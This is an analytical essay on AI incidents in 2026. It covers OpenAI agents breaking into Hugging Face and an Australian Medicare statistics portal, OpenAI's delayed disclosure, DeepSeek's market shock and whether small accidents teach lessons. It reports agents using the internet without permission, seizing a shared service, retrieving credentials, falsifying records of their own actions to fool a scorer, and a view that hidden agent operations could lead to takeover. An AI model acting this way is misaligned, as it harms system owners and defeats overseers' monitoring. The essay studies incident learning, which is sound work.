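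There were also many earlier signs:

| Date in 2026 | Sign |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that they had taken control of it |
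| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |

The first note appeared 60 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

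### Late disclosure and the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Most of the dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

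| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the security flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
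| 24 September | The Australian government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It sent the report to an inbox for security tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it about a day and a half later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

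The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia initially rated the impact as low. By comparison, a 2022 breach at the Australian phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers. The Medicare breach was alarming mainly because an AI agent had carried it out without being told to, and the people responsible for the portal hadn't noticed.

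The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. In a later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said that the agent had retrieved some. It also described activity involving three other Australian health and crime statistics services, with less serious results. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

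Nothing in these accounts suggests that a jump in capability caused the breach, although outsiders can't test the model. The number of runs may matter more. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a breach this serious happened once in 100 million runs, two billion runs would produce about 20 breaches.

By September, a breach of this kind was easy to imagine, because the public had known about the Hugging Face incident for two months and OpenAI was already searching its records for other victims. In June, however, Services Australia had no way of knowing about the relevant warnings, which were inside OpenAI, where agents had been getting around internet restrictions since May.

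Late disclosure also changed the apparent order of events. The public heard about Hugging Face before Medicare, but the Medicare breach happened three weeks earlier. If OpenAI had noticed the breach that day, it would have had a clear warning before it began the July tests. A forecaster who dates incidents by news reports would also misjudge how quickly they are becoming more common. Several months of old incidents can come out in one week after a company reviews its records, which looks like a sudden surge.

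### DeepSeek's market shock

A surprise can also follow from information that has been public for weeks. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. If developers could build such models with fewer chips, they might buy fewer from Nvidia.

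R1 did not raise capabilities above their trend, because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. R1 was unusual because anyone could download it and because DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI per output token. It also showed that a Chinese company was closer to the frontier than many investors had thought.

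The cost may also have been close to its trend. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, at $5.6 million, excluding research, staff and earlier experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged that V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading American models of a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would be normal. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but the calculation is reasonable if his fourfold rate is right.

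The earlier signs were easy to find. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and V3, along with its training cost, in December. R1 had been available for a week before the shares fell. Someone who followed AI research closely could have expected a cheap model of about this quality, but the date and size of the market's reaction would have been much harder to predict. Investors apparently overreacted, since Nvidia's shares were at a new high by the following summer.

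### Whether small accidents prevent large ones

The case for gradual deployment relies partly on the assumption that small accidents will happen before large ones, so that developers can learn from them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and responded by restricting its agents' internet access, isolating them better, spending more on monitoring and pausing some training. The review that followed uncovered the Medicare breach.

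The opposing view is that people get used to small accidents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals on shuttle booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttles had come back safely, and NASA gradually came to accept the damage.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June not to stop its test looks similar, because the agents were already misusing a shared service and responders let them continue. But OpenAI's account supports another explanation, that the company failed to connect the warning signs. An internal team had seen the message board in May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Better communication would help with that problem, but people who have grown used to a risk may ignore it even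 when they have all the facts.

Developers must also learn fast enough to keep up with growth in use and capability. Suppose that every four months the number of runs doubles, and more capable models double the chance that a run causes a serious incident. The expected number of incidents then quadruples every four months. If a developer's safety measures halve the risk per run in that time, it should still expect twice as many incidents as before.

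Learning the right lesson from an incident takes time. METR wants independent investigators to examine why agents misbehave and whether the developer's remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. At the recent pace, the frontier gains about 3.5 ECI points in three months, so the findings would describe models that were already out of date. In METR's own, much shorter inquiry at OpenAI, three investigators spent six days there and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's remedies or its own investigation.

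Governments are slower still. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, but it doesn't plan to introduce its AI safety legislation until 2027.

Cotra is more worried that future accidents may not be visible. Agents in the July incident tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Cotra says this affected records that people might read, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors saw. Both agree the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. If a later group of agents tried to deceive people and succeeded, the early accidents would still happen, but nobody would learn from them.

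She wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which single agents typically edited a test or looked up an answer. Her figure is a personal impression, and some readers asked how a takeover could happen so soon. She has since explained that she expects agents to be able, within six months, to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could follow later. Her comparison is mainly about how many agents cooperate, how long they pursue a forbidden goal and how much they try to hide. Those tendencies could change sharply between two models with similar ECI scores.
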